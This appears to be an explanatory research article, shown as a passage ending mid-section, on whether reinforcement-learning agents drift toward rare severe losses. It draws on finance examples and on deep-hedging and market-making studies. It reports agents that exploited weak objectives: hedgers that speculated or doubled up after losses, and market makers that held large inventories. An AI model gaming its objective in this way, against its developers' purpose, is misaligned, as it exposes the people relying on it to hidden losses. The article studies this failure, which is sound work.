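# Have trained AI agents drifted toward hidden tail exposure? The evidence

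## What would count as drift toward hidden tail exposure

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in some environment, receives a reward (a number that scores how well it is doing) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. An agent may trade shares, steer a car or play a game. Developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way.

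All such training uses a limited number of trials, and some ways of acting do well on almost every trial but terribly on a few, a problem insurers and investors have long known. If those few never occur during training, or barely affect the score, an agent can learn to act this way while all its developers' measurements look good. The agent then has hidden tail exposure, meaning a susceptibility to rare, severe losses that its objective or its sample of trials does not capture.

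There are theoretical reasons to expect optimization to push agents toward hidden tail exposure. Testing whether this has happened in trained agents requires a definition strict enough to exclude the many other ways agents fail.

### The seller of disaster insurance

In AI research, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. For a company that insures houses against earthquakes, the policy in this sense is the rule for which houses it covers and at what price, not the insurance contract. An AI agent's policy is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and outputs an action. An episode is one complete run of a task, from start to finish or failure, such as a game of chess or a drive across town. For the insurer, we can treat a year of business as an episode. The return is the total reward or profit over the episode.

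In most years no large earthquake strikes, and an earthquake insurer makes a modest profit. On rare occasions a large earthquake hits a city, and the insurer pays out decades of premiums at once. A chart of its yearly returns would show a tall cluster of small gains and, far to the left, a thin scatter of enormous losses. That scatter is the tail of the distribution, and the lopsided shape is called negative skew.

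Anyone can run the same business in financial markets by selling put options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike, until a fixed date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a trader sells a put with a strike of 93. If the index stays above 93, the option expires worthless and the trader keeps the premium the buyer paid. If the index drops to 70, the trader owes 23, which is likely to be many times the premium. Traders call a put like this one "out of the money", because it pays nothing unless the price first falls some distance. *Risk Premia* (2014) treats option selling as the textbook negatively skewed strategy and measures the skewness using variance swaps, which are baskets of options that pay according to how much a price fluctuates. The returns from selling these swaps were negatively skewed in all six markets tested, which included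 crude oil, gold, currencies and share indices.

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) gives the classic illustration of how good such a business can look. Lo invented a fund, Capital Decimation Partners, and calculated its results from real market prices between January 1992 and December 1999. The fund returned an average of 3.7% a month, against 1.4% for the S&P 500 index. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index lost money in 36. An investor's stake would have grown about 27-fold in the fund, against 3.7-fold in the index. The fund's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the riskless interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, was 1.94, against 0.98 for the index.

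The fund behind these figures sells as many S&P 500 puts each month as its collateral allows, with strikes about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry.

In Lo's monthly figures, the fund's worst months were August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. Its best were October and November 1998, when it gained 27.0% and 22.8%. Lo says in a note that a real fund would probably have closed after September and missed the rebound. The published record includes the rebound, and the skewness of its 96 monthly returns is slightly positive, at roughly 0.2. A statistician who had these eight years of returns but didn't know the strategy would therefore find no negative skew, even though the fund did nothing except sell disaster insurance.

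The strategy doesn't need options either. Lo's second fictional fund only buys and sells shares. When the price of one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013, and when the price recovered, it sold. These trades reproduce, step by step, the payoff of having sold a put on that stock with a strike of $25, though they look like ordinary bargain-hunting. An agent that can only buy and sell can therefore end up in effect selling insurance without ever holding an option.

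LJM, a pair of Illinois investment firms, ran a real version of the option-selling strategy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued, and its *Complaint* (2021) alleges that LJM told investors in its mutual fund to expect a loss of about 20% on the worst possible day. The firm's risk officer had doubled the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounded up. LJM's own stress tests, which replayed past crashes, often showed losses close to or above the funds' entire value. Over two trading days in February 2018, the funds lost about 80%, more than $1 billion. The defendants settled without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2025).

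Selling insurance is still not a bad bargain in itself. *Risk Premia* argues that sellers earn a premium because the risk is so lopsided. It is hard to tell how generous that premium is. Earlier researchers took the large past returns from selling out-of-the-money puts as a sign that these options are overpriced, but *Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2007) found the same returns compatible with a standard option-pricing model. If financial economists disagree about this with years of market prices to study, an agent may well be unable to settle it from a few hundred training episodes.

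### Why a short test favours the wrong policy

A small example with invented numbers isolates the mechanism. Policy A earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 150 with probability 0.01. Policy B earns 0.5 every time. The average return of A is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51,

so B is better by about 1 per trial, and anyone who sticks with A will lose money in the long run.

Suppose a developer does not know these odds and tests A on 50 trials. If the trials are independent and each has probability p of a loss, the chance of seeing no loss in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Here that is 0.99^50, or about 61%. When no loss occurs, A earns exactly 1 per trial and looks twice as good as B.

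In the other 39% of cases, A looks worse than it is. A single loss in 50 trials gives an average of (49 − 150)/50 = −2.02. So a 50-trial test returns either 1 or a value of −2.02 or lower, never anything close to the true average of −0.51. The errors cancel when averaged over all the tests one might run, and in that sense the test is fair.

The fairness disappears once someone uses the results to choose a policy. If ten policies with the same odds as A are each tested on their own 50 trials, the chance that all ten suffer a loss is 0.395^10, or about 1 in 11,000. A developer who keeps the top scorer will therefore almost certainly keep a policy like A that happened to avoid a loss, and discard B. In a related calculation for fund managers, Lo finds that the best performer among thirty funds with no skill has, on average, a Sharpe ratio of 2.04, which is higher than that of Capital Decimation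 Partners. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection, because each update shifts the policy toward whatever has scored well so far.

More trials help a great deal. With 500 trials and k losses, A collects (500 − k) − 150k = 500 − 151k, while B collects 250. One loss leaves A with 349, still ahead. Two losses leave it with 198, behind. A therefore wins the comparison only if it meets at most one loss:

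- no loss: 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%
- exactly one loss: 500 × 0.01 × 0.99^499 ≈ 3.3%

Together that is about 4%, down from 61%.

A developer can use a rule from surgery to decide how long a clean record to demand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons judging an operation that has not yet caused a death: after n trials without the event, its probability could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rule follows from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p. Fifty clean trials thus leave room for a loss rate of 6%. A is worth choosing over B only if its loss rate is below about 0.33%, the point at which 1 − 151p equals 0.5, and establishing that takes roughly 900 clean trials. If the loss were 1,500 instead of 150, it would take about 9,000, because a worse disaster has to be correspondingly rarer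 before the policy is worth having. Measuring the rate of a rare event takes even more data. Lo calculates that estimating a yearly risk of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point would require 475 years of observations.

B can also be seen as A with insurance. It gives up 0.5 per trial to avoid a loss that averages 151 × 0.01 = 1.51 per trial, so the insurance is worth having. But over 50 trials in which the loss never occurs, the insurance only lowers the return, and an optimizer that works from those trials will drop it. Fund managers who buy puts for protection know this cost well, and *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) lists "carry drag" among the things a manager must decide how much of to bear. An agent can thus drift toward tail exposure without taking up any new gamble, just by dropping a routine precaution such as slowing down at an empty junction.

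### The four conditions

The claim that a trained agent has drifted toward hidden tail exposure combines four claims, and people often mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

A policy has *exposure* if it risks a loss that is unlikely on any single trial but large enough that counting it properly would change our assessment of the policy. If the loss is also too infrequent to appear reliably in random trials, it is a significant rare event. The loss need not have happened yet. An experimenter can calculate the exposure from known odds or trigger the loss in a simulator.

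*Concealment* means that the process that shaped the agent gave the loss too little weight. This may happen because the loss never occurred in the sample, as in the 50-trial test, though the objective would have counted it. It may also happen because the objective mismeasures the loss, in which case extra data does not help. Suppose a developer scores policies by Value-at-Risk at the 95% level, the threshold that marks off the worst 5% of outcomes. A's loss occurs in only 1% of trials, so even after a million trials the threshold is a gain of 1 and A looks riskless. (Conditional Value-at-Risk, which averages the outcomes beyond the threshold, would show an average loss of 29.2.) The Sharpe ratio has a different flaw. It measures risk by standard deviation, which penalizes a large gain as heavily as a large loss, so a manager can raise the ratio by giving up the best outcomes and accepting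 a fatter tail of bad ones.

"Proper weight" has to be judged against the purpose developers state for the agent, independently of the result. Otherwise, any gamble that someone later regrets would qualify. If developers built the agent to reduce risk but its objective rewards it for taking on more, the objective gives the loss too little weight. Whether the exposure is hidden also depends on the agent's training and selection, regardless of what people know. At LJM, according to the SEC, investors did not know about the danger, while the firm's own stress tests showed it every trading day.

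*Learning* means that the exposure came from training or selection. Selection includes a researcher training twenty versions of an agent and publishing the one with the best score. Exposure that a designer put in by hand, such as a fixed level of borrowing or an instruction to take risks, does not count. Capital Decimation Partners, the most famous example of hidden tail exposure, is not an example of drift because Lo wrote its rule himself. It does show that such policies exist and look excellent, which makes it plausible that an optimizer would find them.

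*Direction* means that exposure rose as optimization proceeded. Showing this requires measuring both the trained policy and an earlier or untrained version with a test that can detect rare, large losses. The simplest measure of exposure is the probability of the loss times its size. A study that examines only the finished agent can show that the agent is exposed, but not whether training increased its exposure. The optimization must also have caused the rise. The SEC alleges that LJM took riskier positions in late 2017 to reach its return targets, but that rise in exposure would not count because people chose it.

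### Hard cases

Four kinds of agent resemble the thing in question closely enough to cause confusion.

| Agent | Exposure | Concealment | Learning | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not finished learning | Yes | Often | No | No: exposure is falling |
| Takes a known gamble that its objective favours | Yes | No | Yes | Often |
| Buys lottery tickets | No | No: only a gain is hidden | Possibly | No |
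| Fails only in conditions it never met | Yes, if they can occur | Yes, from the sample | Not by itself | Not by itself |

The most common source of false alarms is probably an agent that hasn't finished learning. For example, a walking robot might fall in half of its episodes when training starts and in one out of 200 when it ends. A 50-episode test would miss the remaining falls 78% of the time, so they are rare, severe and well hidden. But training has cut the exposure a hundredfold. The falls are harder to see because there are fewer of them, which is easy to mistake for the problem getting worse. A remaining fall is just as dangerous to someone standing next to the robot either way, but the distinction matters a lot to developers because more training of the same kind would help this robot and harm one that had drifted.

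An example of the known gamble is a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 20 otherwise. Its average is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, which beats B's 0.5. An agent that learns this policy over a million trials has incurred the loss about ten thousand times and gives it full weight in the average. Lo notes that catastrophe reinsurers, the firms that insure other insurers, likewise sell tail risk with full knowledge of the odds and set aside capital to match. One can still think the agent reckless, but that is an objection to a goal its developers chose openly. It would be concealment only if they had asked for an agent that avoids such losses.

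The lottery player has the opposite profile, with frequent small losses and a rare large gain. If a ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 900, the average return is −0.1. Buying it is foolish, but the most the player can lose is the price of the ticket, and that loss shows up on nearly every trial. Short tests make this habit look even worse than it is, since 50 trials contain no win 95% of the time. The same bias makes selling disaster insurance look good and makes buying insurance, or anything else that costs a little each time and pays off rarely, look bad. So an agent's preference for long shots, even if wasteful, is not evidence of drift toward hidden tail exposure.

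The last case is the hardest to classify. A driving agent trained only on dry roads meets ice and crashes. The loss is severe, and the sample of trials could not have shown it. But an untrained agent would have crashed too, and nothing in training rewarded the agent for driving badly on ice. Without more information, this is a gap in the agent's training. The agent meets all four conditions if its cornering speed rose gradually during training because faster cornering always earned more reward on dry roads, and a patch of ice that would have caused the early version to skid harmlessly became fatal for the late one. The two kinds of agent may crash on the same bend in the same way, and they can be distinguished only by a record of how each drove earlier in training.

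## Hedging agents that learned to speculate

A bank that has sold an option owes its customer an unknown amount on a fixed date. The bank can hedge this risk by trading the underlying asset until then, so that its trading gains cover what it owes. In deep hedging, which Hans Buehler and co-authors introduced in 2019, a neural network learns to do this trading by practising on simulated markets.

Hedging agents are a good place to look for hidden tail exposure because their purpose is clearly to reduce risk. In some experiments, they learned to place large bets instead.

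### From delta hedging to deep hedging

Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a bank sells a call option on it for 3.16, with a strike of 100 and 63 trading days to expiry. A call gives its buyer the right to buy at the strike price, so the bank loses money if the index rises far enough. If the index ends at 112, the bank owes 12.

The traditional defence is delta hedging. An option's delta is how much its price changes when the underlying asset rises by 1. If the delta is 0.5, the bank holds half a unit of the index for each call it has sold, so when the index rises by 1, the bank loses 0.5 on the option and gains 0.5 on its holding. Delta moves toward 1 as the call becomes more likely to pay and toward 0 as it becomes less likely, so the bank has to keep adjusting the holding. In an idealized market with continuous trading and no costs, these adjustments would cancel the risk completely,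 but a bank that trades once a day is left with some error.

A deep hedging agent replaces the delta formula with a learned policy. One episode covers the life of one option:

1. The bank puts the 3.16 into a trading account.
2. Each day, the network takes in the account's value, the index level, the current volatility and the time left, and outputs the number of index units to hold until the next day. The account borrows money if it needs to.
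3. On the last day, the bank pays its customer. The hedging error is what it owes minus what the account holds, so a positive error is a loss and a negative error is a profit.
4. After a batch of episodes, usually 1,000, the training algorithm calculates a risk measure from all the errors and adjusts the network to lower it.

The agent learns whatever trading pattern minimizes the risk measure in step 4, without being instructed to imitate delta hedging.

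### How a risk measure can reward a bet

A common choice is Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR). Writing ξ for the hedging error and α for the level, the formula is

CVaR_α(ξ) = E[ξ | ξ ≥ VaR_α(ξ)].

Here VaR_α(ξ) is the Value-at-Risk, the threshold that the error does not exceed with probability α, and E[… | …] is the average over cases that meet the condition after the bar. At a level of 95%, CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes. At a level of 1%, it averages the worst 99%, which is close to an ordinary average.

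An example with invented numbers shows how much the CVaR level matters. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. A careful hedge loses 1 unit in five of them and gains 1 unit in the other five. A bet gains 4 units in nine of them and loses 20 units in the tenth. Lower CVaR is better, and a negative value means an average profit.

| CVaR level | Outcomes averaged | Careful hedge | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
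| 90% | Worst 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 80% | Worst 2 | 1 | (20 − 4)/2 = 8 |
| 50% | Worst 5 | 1 | (20 − 16)/5 = 0.8 |
| 10% | Worst 9 | (5 − 4)/9 ≈ 0.11 | (20 − 32)/9 ≈ −1.33 |

Every row's calculation includes the loss of 20. At the lower levels, the average also includes enough of the gains to offset it, so an optimizer will prefer the bet.

A negative CVaR creates another problem, because doubling every position also doubles the CVaR. A bet that scores −1.33 would score −2.67 at twice the size, so minimizing CVaR favors enlarging the bet until it reaches some outside limit.

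Financial researchers call a strategy a statistical arbitrage if it needs no starting capital and has a negative risk measure, which means it ranks as less risky than doing nothing. The bet in the table would qualify at the 10% level but not at 50%, though an optimizer would choose it over the careful hedge at both levels.

### Speculation in a simulated market

Horikawa and Nakagawa argued in 2024 that, under certain conditions, a deep hedging agent's policy is an ordinary hedge with a statistical arbitrage added. They assumed a complete market, in which trading can reproduce any option's payoff exactly. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also happens in a more realistic market, where some hedging error is unavoidable.

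They simulated an index with a GARCH model fitted to daily S&P 500 data from 2016 to 2020. In this model, turbulent days tend to follow one another, and a fall raises volatility more than a rise does. The simulated index rises by an average of 0.06% a day, or about 15% a year, while borrowing costs 2.66% a year. Anyone in this market can therefore expect to make money by borrowing to buy the index, but risks heavy losses when it falls.

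François and colleagues trained agents at eight CVaR levels on 400,000 simulated paths and tested them on 100,000 new ones. The agents had sold the call described above, priced at 3.16. To isolate any trading beyond hedging, the researchers subtracted the delta-hedging position from each agent's position every day and calculated the profit on the difference. The payment to the customer cancels out, leaving only the profit or loss from the extra trading.

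| CVaR level in training | Rank correlation with delta hedging | Average profit on the difference | CVaR of the difference, at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.270 | 1.372 | −1.306 |
| 10% | −0.272 | 1.371 | −1.038 |
| 20% | −0.273 | 1.371 | −0.807 |
| 50% | −0.273 | 1.370 | 0.071 |
| 85% | 0.939 | −0.039 | 1.208 |
| 90% | 0.963 | −0.225 | 1.599 |
| 95% | 0.969 | −0.369 | 2.121 |

At levels of 50% and below, the agents had almost stopped hedging. Delta hedging explained 0.3% of the variation in their positions, compared with 77% to 82% at the higher levels. Their extra trading earned about 1.37 per option on average, more than 40% of the option's price. The distribution of these profits had a very fat left tail, which the researchers chart but don't quantify.

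The average profit barely changes between the 1% and 50% levels, which suggests that the agents at these levels all found much the same bet, perhaps the largest one they could afford. At the 50% level, the extra trading lost 0.07 on average over the worse half of the test paths, so it must have gained about 2.81 on average over the better half.

The agent trained at the 95% level in effect bought insurance. Compared with delta hedging, it gave up 0.37 of average profit and reduced its average loss in the worst 5% of cases from about 3.22 to 3.10. The speculators improved by much more than this 0.12 on their own measures. The agent trained at the 1% level, for example, beat delta hedging by 1.37 on the measure it was trained to minimize. If we judged the agents by how much they improved their training scores, the speculators would look by far the most successful.

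François and colleagues didn't test any level between 50% and 85%, so it's unclear where the change happens or how sudden it is. The level at which it happens would probably depend on how strong the market's upward trend is, since a stronger trend makes the bet more profitable.

### The borrowing limit and doubling up

These agents also had a borrowing limit of 100, about the starting price of one unit of the index. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) had introduced such a limit in *Enhancing Deep Hedging of Options with Implied Volatility Surface Feedback Information* because agents with the usual network design tended to adopt doubling strategies. After a loss, an agent would increase its position by several orders of magnitude each period until it had recovered the money.

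Gamblers have long used a milder version of this. A player who bets 1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss will end nearly every session ahead by 1. But there is a 1 in 64 chance of losing six times in a row, which costs 63. The policy makes small, steady profits but has rare, severe losses, much like selling disaster insurance.

The risk measures in that study included CVaR at the 95% and 99% levels, which should give heavy weight to a ruinous loss. One possible explanation is that no ruinous losing streak occurred in training. If the index were equally likely to rise or fall each day, the chance of 30 losing days in a row from a given date would be about 1 in a billion, and 400,000 training paths would almost certainly contain no such run. The sample would then not include the loss, and raising the CVaR level would not reveal it. Testing this would require measuring the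 uncapped agents on paths with long losing streaks and comparing them with copies saved earlier in training.

### Removing the market's upward trend

In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) attribute hedging agents' speculation to the simulated markets they train in. Developers build these simulators from historical prices. The S&P 500 had risen over the decade before the paper, and Buehler and colleagues warn that such data would give a machine the impression that selling puts and holding the index is a winning strategy. Lo's fictional fund also sold index puts.

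They work out the effect exactly for one objective, exponential utility, in a market without trading costs. Exponential utility scores a profit of x as (1 − e^(−λx))/λ, where a larger λ means a stronger aversion to risk. With λ = 1, a profit of 3 scores 0.95 and a loss of 3 scores about −19. Even under this heavy penalty for losses, the best policy turns out to be the sum of two parts:

learned position = true hedge + best bet for someone who has sold nothing.

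The bet depends only on the market's trend, which finance papers call its drift, and not on the option the bank sold. The trend is notoriously hard to estimate, and if the simulator's trend is too optimistic, the agent will bet too much.

Their remedy is to remove the trend from the simulated data before training the hedge:

1. Train an agent that has sold no options, so that all it can do is look for profitable bets.
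2. Give each simulated path a new weight. The weight is low where this agent made money and high where it lost money.
3. Train the hedging agent on the reweighted paths.

Suppose the index rises by 2 on half of the paths and falls by 1 on the other half, for an average rise of 0.5. Reweighting the same paths so that the rising ones have a total weight of one third and the falling ones two thirds brings the average to zero, so holding the index is no longer profitable on average. In the full method, no trading strategy has a positive expected profit after costs under the new weights.

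Buehler and colleagues tried this on a simulator fitted to the EURO STOXX 50, a European share index. After reweighting 100,000 paths, they trained a new agent to look for profitable bets, and its gains clustered tightly around zero. In a second simulator, built from neural networks, they trained two agents to hedge an option with a fixed payout, one on the original paths and one on the reweighted paths. The results of the agent trained on the original paths had wider tails. Once the researchers subtracted its bet, the two agents' results matched, as the formula predicts.

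They then changed the market slightly, in a direction that hurt anyone relying on the old trend. The original agent's results became much worse, while those of the agent trained without the trend hardly changed. This is direct evidence that the speculating agent had an exposure that its training data did not reveal. But the hidden problem was a mistaken average, which would affect the agent's results all the time, rather than a rare disaster missing from the sample.

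François and colleagues doubt that the remedy is always enough. Their agent at the 50% level was speculating, but its extra trading had a CVaR of 0.071, slightly above zero, so it did not formally count as statistical arbitrage. A method that removes only statistical arbitrages might not remove such bets.

This objection may depend on how the term is defined. Buehler and colleagues use it for any strategy with a positive expected gain, which includes a bet that earns 1.37 on average. Their reweighting should therefore remove the profit from this bet too.

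More seriously, removing the trend doesn't give a low-level agent a reason to hedge. At a level near 1%, CVaR is almost an ordinary average, and in a market without a trend or trading costs all strategies have the same average, so the agent would be nearly indifferent between a careful hedge and a reckless position. Neither group trained a low-level agent on data without a trend, so we can only guess how it would behave.

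### Agents that hedged without speculating

*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) later found no speculative layer. Its agents had sold a straddle, which is a call and a put with the same strike, and could hedge with a longer-dated call as well as the index. The benchmark was delta-gamma hedging, which also protects against changes in delta.

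With no trading costs, the agent trained on CVaR at 95% cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from 1.93 to 0.51. The researchers again examined the difference between the agents' positions and the benchmark's. The risk measure of this difference was well above zero at every level of trading costs, and its profits were either symmetric around zero or tilted toward losses. The agents' option holdings were also unrelated to how much the market was paying people to hold such options.

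The result fits the earlier experiment, because the researchers used only objectives that had already looked safe. These were CVaR at 95%, the average squared error, and a version of the squared error that counts only losses. They also added a penalty to stop the doubling behaviour. It applied if the account fell short of the option's value by more than its starting capital at any time before expiry. The study therefore supports the idea that a suitable objective and a safeguard can prevent speculation, but it can't show which of them prevented it.

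It also found a milder problem with timing. When trading was costly, the agent trained on CVaR let its account stray further from the option's value before expiry, because training penalized only the final error. A real bank, like a real version of Lo's fund, might fail before it could recover.

Two studies from 2026 used real option prices. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to hedge the options that a dealer accumulates by trading with clients. The agent trained on S&P 500 data from 1996 to 2017, in episodes of 40 trading days, to minimise CVaR at 95%, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes. In tests on data from 2018 to 2023, that average was 77.7, which is 3.1% lower than the 80.2 for delta hedging.

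The agent bet on the market's direction by keeping a position that gained when the index fell, which is the opposite of selling disaster insurance. Compared with delta hedging, it cut tail losses by 8.9% in volatile falling markets but increased them by 9.9% in volatile rising markets and 7.4% in calm rising ones. On average, it gave up 0.65 of profit per episode for this protection.

The 3.1% is hard to trust because all the test episodes come from one historical period. Many of the 40-day windows overlap, so one crash can appear in dozens of them. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the data in blocks of 63 trading days, they estimated the improvement at 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +8.1. The improvement could be due to chance, although all five training runs showed it.

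Comparing training data is perhaps more informative. Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of agent in a simulated market with constant volatility and no crashes, then tested it on the real data. As one would expect without crashes in the training data, the agent learned no protective position, and its tail loss was about 1% larger than that of delta hedging. But it stayed close to delta hedging and did not start selling crash insurance to others.

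They also trained agents on Value-at-Risk at 95%, which an optimizer could exploit by pushing its losses beyond the threshold. These agents did not, and their average loss in the worst 5% of episodes improved by 1.9 points. A flaw in an objective therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will exploit it. These agents may have failed to exploit this one partly because they had little room to do so. They could only choose a hedge between −0.2 and 2 times the delta-neutral amount, and they observed only the index level and the total delta of the options.

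Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, studied an agent that hedges a bank's call option by selling the index short. The reward penalized each day's loss and gave no credit for gains. In each test year from 2015 to 2023, the agent's average hedge was smaller than the standard delta formula gives. This often makes sense, because rising volatility tends to lift option prices when the index falls, so the owner of a call needs less protection.

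In 2022, the index fell by 19.9% and volatility provided little help. On days when both the index and the call lost value, the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, while the standard hedge recovered slightly more than 100%. The agent's total reward was clearly worse that year, but its average result in the worst 5% of episodes was no worse than the standard hedge's in any of the nine years. The owner of a call can lose no more than the call's price, so a hedge that is somewhat too small does not expose the owner to the kind of tail losses a seller faces.

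### Does following the objective count as drift?

The low-level agents of François and colleagues are the strongest candidates for drift among these experiments. They meet the condition of *exposure* because their extra trading risked large losses that a bank trying to hedge would not accept. They also meet the condition of *learning* because the networks began with random weights and nobody programmed the bet. The researchers did set a borrowing limit by hand, but it made the bet smaller.

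Whether the tail exposure was hidden is more debatable. The tail was plainly visible in the 100,000 test paths, and the training paths came from the same simulated market, so more data would not have changed the agents' behaviour. The losses were hidden in the sense that the objective let ordinary gains offset them.

One could object that nothing was hidden. At the 1% CVaR level, the agent counted practically every loss in full and correctly found that the bet was profitable on average, like the reinsurer that knowingly accepts a good gamble. The researchers also point out that a low CVaR level does not match the aim of keeping hedging errors small, and they included such levels to see what would happen.

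This objection fails because the agents' job was to hedge, not to make money, and for hedging the objective gave severe losses far too little weight. The experiment thus demonstrates concealment of a kind that developers can find by comparing the objective with its purpose. It is not evidence that having too few trials misleads agents. The doubling strategies may be an example of that, if the explanation based on missing losing streaks is right.

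The evidence on the remaining condition, *direction*, is incomplete. François and colleagues compared trained agents with delta hedging and with each other. Changing only the CVaR level turned a hedger into a speculator, which is good evidence that the objective caused the speculation. But they did not report how tail exposure changed during training.

Total tail exposure may not have risen during training. A network with random weights might begin by holding almost none of the index, which would leave the call it had sold unprotected and lead to heavy losses whenever the index surged. Training at a low level could have replaced large losses in rising markets with large losses in falling ones, and total exposure could have ended up higher or lower. The code is public, so anyone could check by saving copies of a low-level agent throughout training and measuring the worst 1% of each copy's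 results on the same test paths.

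## Trading agents rewarded for profit

A hedging agent that speculates is plainly doing the wrong job. An agent rewarded for profit is a less clear case, because selling disaster insurance can be a good way to make money. Concealment is harder to establish for such an agent.

The cleanest test would be to let an agent sell options, reward it for profit, and measure the skewness of its returns at several points in training. Agents that make markets in shares or trade Bitcoin swaps don't sell options, but they can also earn a steady income for bearing the risk of a sudden loss, so training them for profit could produce a similar strategy.

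### How a market maker earns and loses money

A market maker offers to both buy and sell the same share throughout the day, and makes its money from the difference between the two prices. Suppose the best offers from other traders are to buy at 100.00 and to sell at 100.50, so the mid-price is 100.25. The market maker offers to buy 100 shares at 99.50 and to sell 100 at 101.00. If other traders accept both offers, it earns 150 and holds no shares at the end.

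The danger is that they accept only one, which leaves the market maker holding shares it didn't want or owing shares it must buy back later. This position is its inventory, and inventory risk is the chance that the price moves against it. In a falling market, the offers to buy keep filling while the offers to sell don't, so a careless market maker keeps accumulating shares, much like Lo's fictional fund that bought after price falls. Market making can therefore produce many small gains and an occasional large loss without any options.

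### Rewarding plain profit

In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Spooner, Savani and colleagues trained and tested market-making agents on records of orders and trades in ten European shares from January to August 2010. They used about 120 days of data for training and 40 later days for testing. The agents traded 1,000 shares per order and could hold or owe up to 10,000.

The researchers split the profit in each short interval into two parts:

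- S, the spread income: shares sold × (sale price − mid-price) + shares bought × (mid-price − purchase price)
- I, the inventory gain: inventory × change in the mid-price

They then compared three rewards, in which η (eta) sets the strength of the damping:

- plain profit: S + I
- symmetric damping: S + I − ηI
- asymmetric damping: S + I − max(0, ηI)

Asymmetric damping reduces the gains from inventory but not the losses. For example, suppose η is 0.6, the agent holds 1,000 shares, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.10.

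| Reward | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain profit | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Symmetric damping | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| Asymmetric damping | +40 | −100 | −30 |

Only the asymmetric reward penalizes an agent, on average, for holding shares for no reason. Under the other two, a large position does not change the agent's average reward, and a short run of lucky price moves in the training data can make the position look profitable.

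The test results for five of the shares appear below as average daily profit plus or minus one standard deviation. Spooner and colleagues divide each profit by the share's average spread to make the shares comparable, and the figures below are in units of 10,000 spreads.

| Share | Plain profit | Symmetric, η = 0.6 | Asymmetric, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.45 ± 155.31 | −11.80 ± 214.15 | 13.88 ± 10.60 |
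| GSK | 13.45 ± 29.91 | 30.04 ± 135.89 | 9.59 ± 10.72 |
| Vodafone | 6.65 ± 37.26 | 8.87 ± 93.14 | 9.63 ± 6.94 |
| Santander | 39.59 ± 255.68 | 27.38 ± 155.93 | 5.79 ± 13.24 |
| ING | −11.01 ± 343.28 | 90.05 ± 446.09 | −6.74 ± 68.80 |

Asymmetric damping reduced the standard deviation for all ten shares, by factors of about 3 to 36. Average profit rose for five shares and fell for the other five. The apparent fall in average profit on Santander is weak evidence of a real decline, since the 40-day average of 39.59 has a standard error of about 40.

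The agents' behaviour also changed. Spooner and colleagues describe the inventories of the agents trained on plain profit as large and biased to one side, though they give only a chart and no average. On HSBC, the inventories began to shrink at an η of about 0.05, and at about 0.1 the agents settled on a different kind of policy. The final agent, which combined asymmetric damping with more information about the market, held or owed an average of 104 HSBC shares, compared with 2,678 for a rule that always quoted at the same distance from the mid-price. Across the ten stocks, the final agent's average ranged from 1 to 229 shares.

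This experiment also offers some evidence on the direction of drift, which the hedging studies mostly lacked. Training on plain profit seems to have increased risk. On HSBC, a policy that chose its actions at random lost money steadily, but its daily standard deviation was only 5.63, against 155.31 for the agent trained on plain profit. One of the random policy's ten possible actions was to sell off inventory, which helped limit its risk. During training on HSBC, the standard deviation of the plain-profit agent's rewards kept growing, while it fell for agents trained with an η of 0.1 or more.

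But it's doubtful that this was *tail* risk. A standard deviation counts large gains as well as large losses, and an agent that speculates in both directions can expect many of each. Spooner and colleagues report neither skewness nor the worst day. A daily swing of 155 would also be obvious within a week, so the risk was visible in the sample. As with the hedgers' bets, the risk was missing from the objective, because a reward based only on profit doesn't penalize large inventories, which a market maker is supposed to avoid.

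### Inventory penalties in later work

Many researchers now subtract a penalty for inventory directly. In Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, the reward in each period is profit minus γ|Q|, where Q is the inventory and γ (gamma) is the penalty per unit, all divided by the number of units the agent may have on offer. Their agents traded in simulated sessions of ten minutes and had to clear their inventory at the end. The researchers trained each agent with γ at 0.01 and again at zero, and tested it on 10,000 new sessions. These are the results for agents that could offer two units at a time:

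| Other traders in the market | Profit with penalty | Profit without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random traders only | 6.03 ± 2.81 | 7.95 ± 8.20 |
| Also traders who react to imbalances between buy and sell orders | 9.11 ± 2.20 | 9.55 ± 3.05 |
| Also traders who follow longer-lasting imbalances | 8.55 ± 2.40 | 9.05 ± 3.55 |

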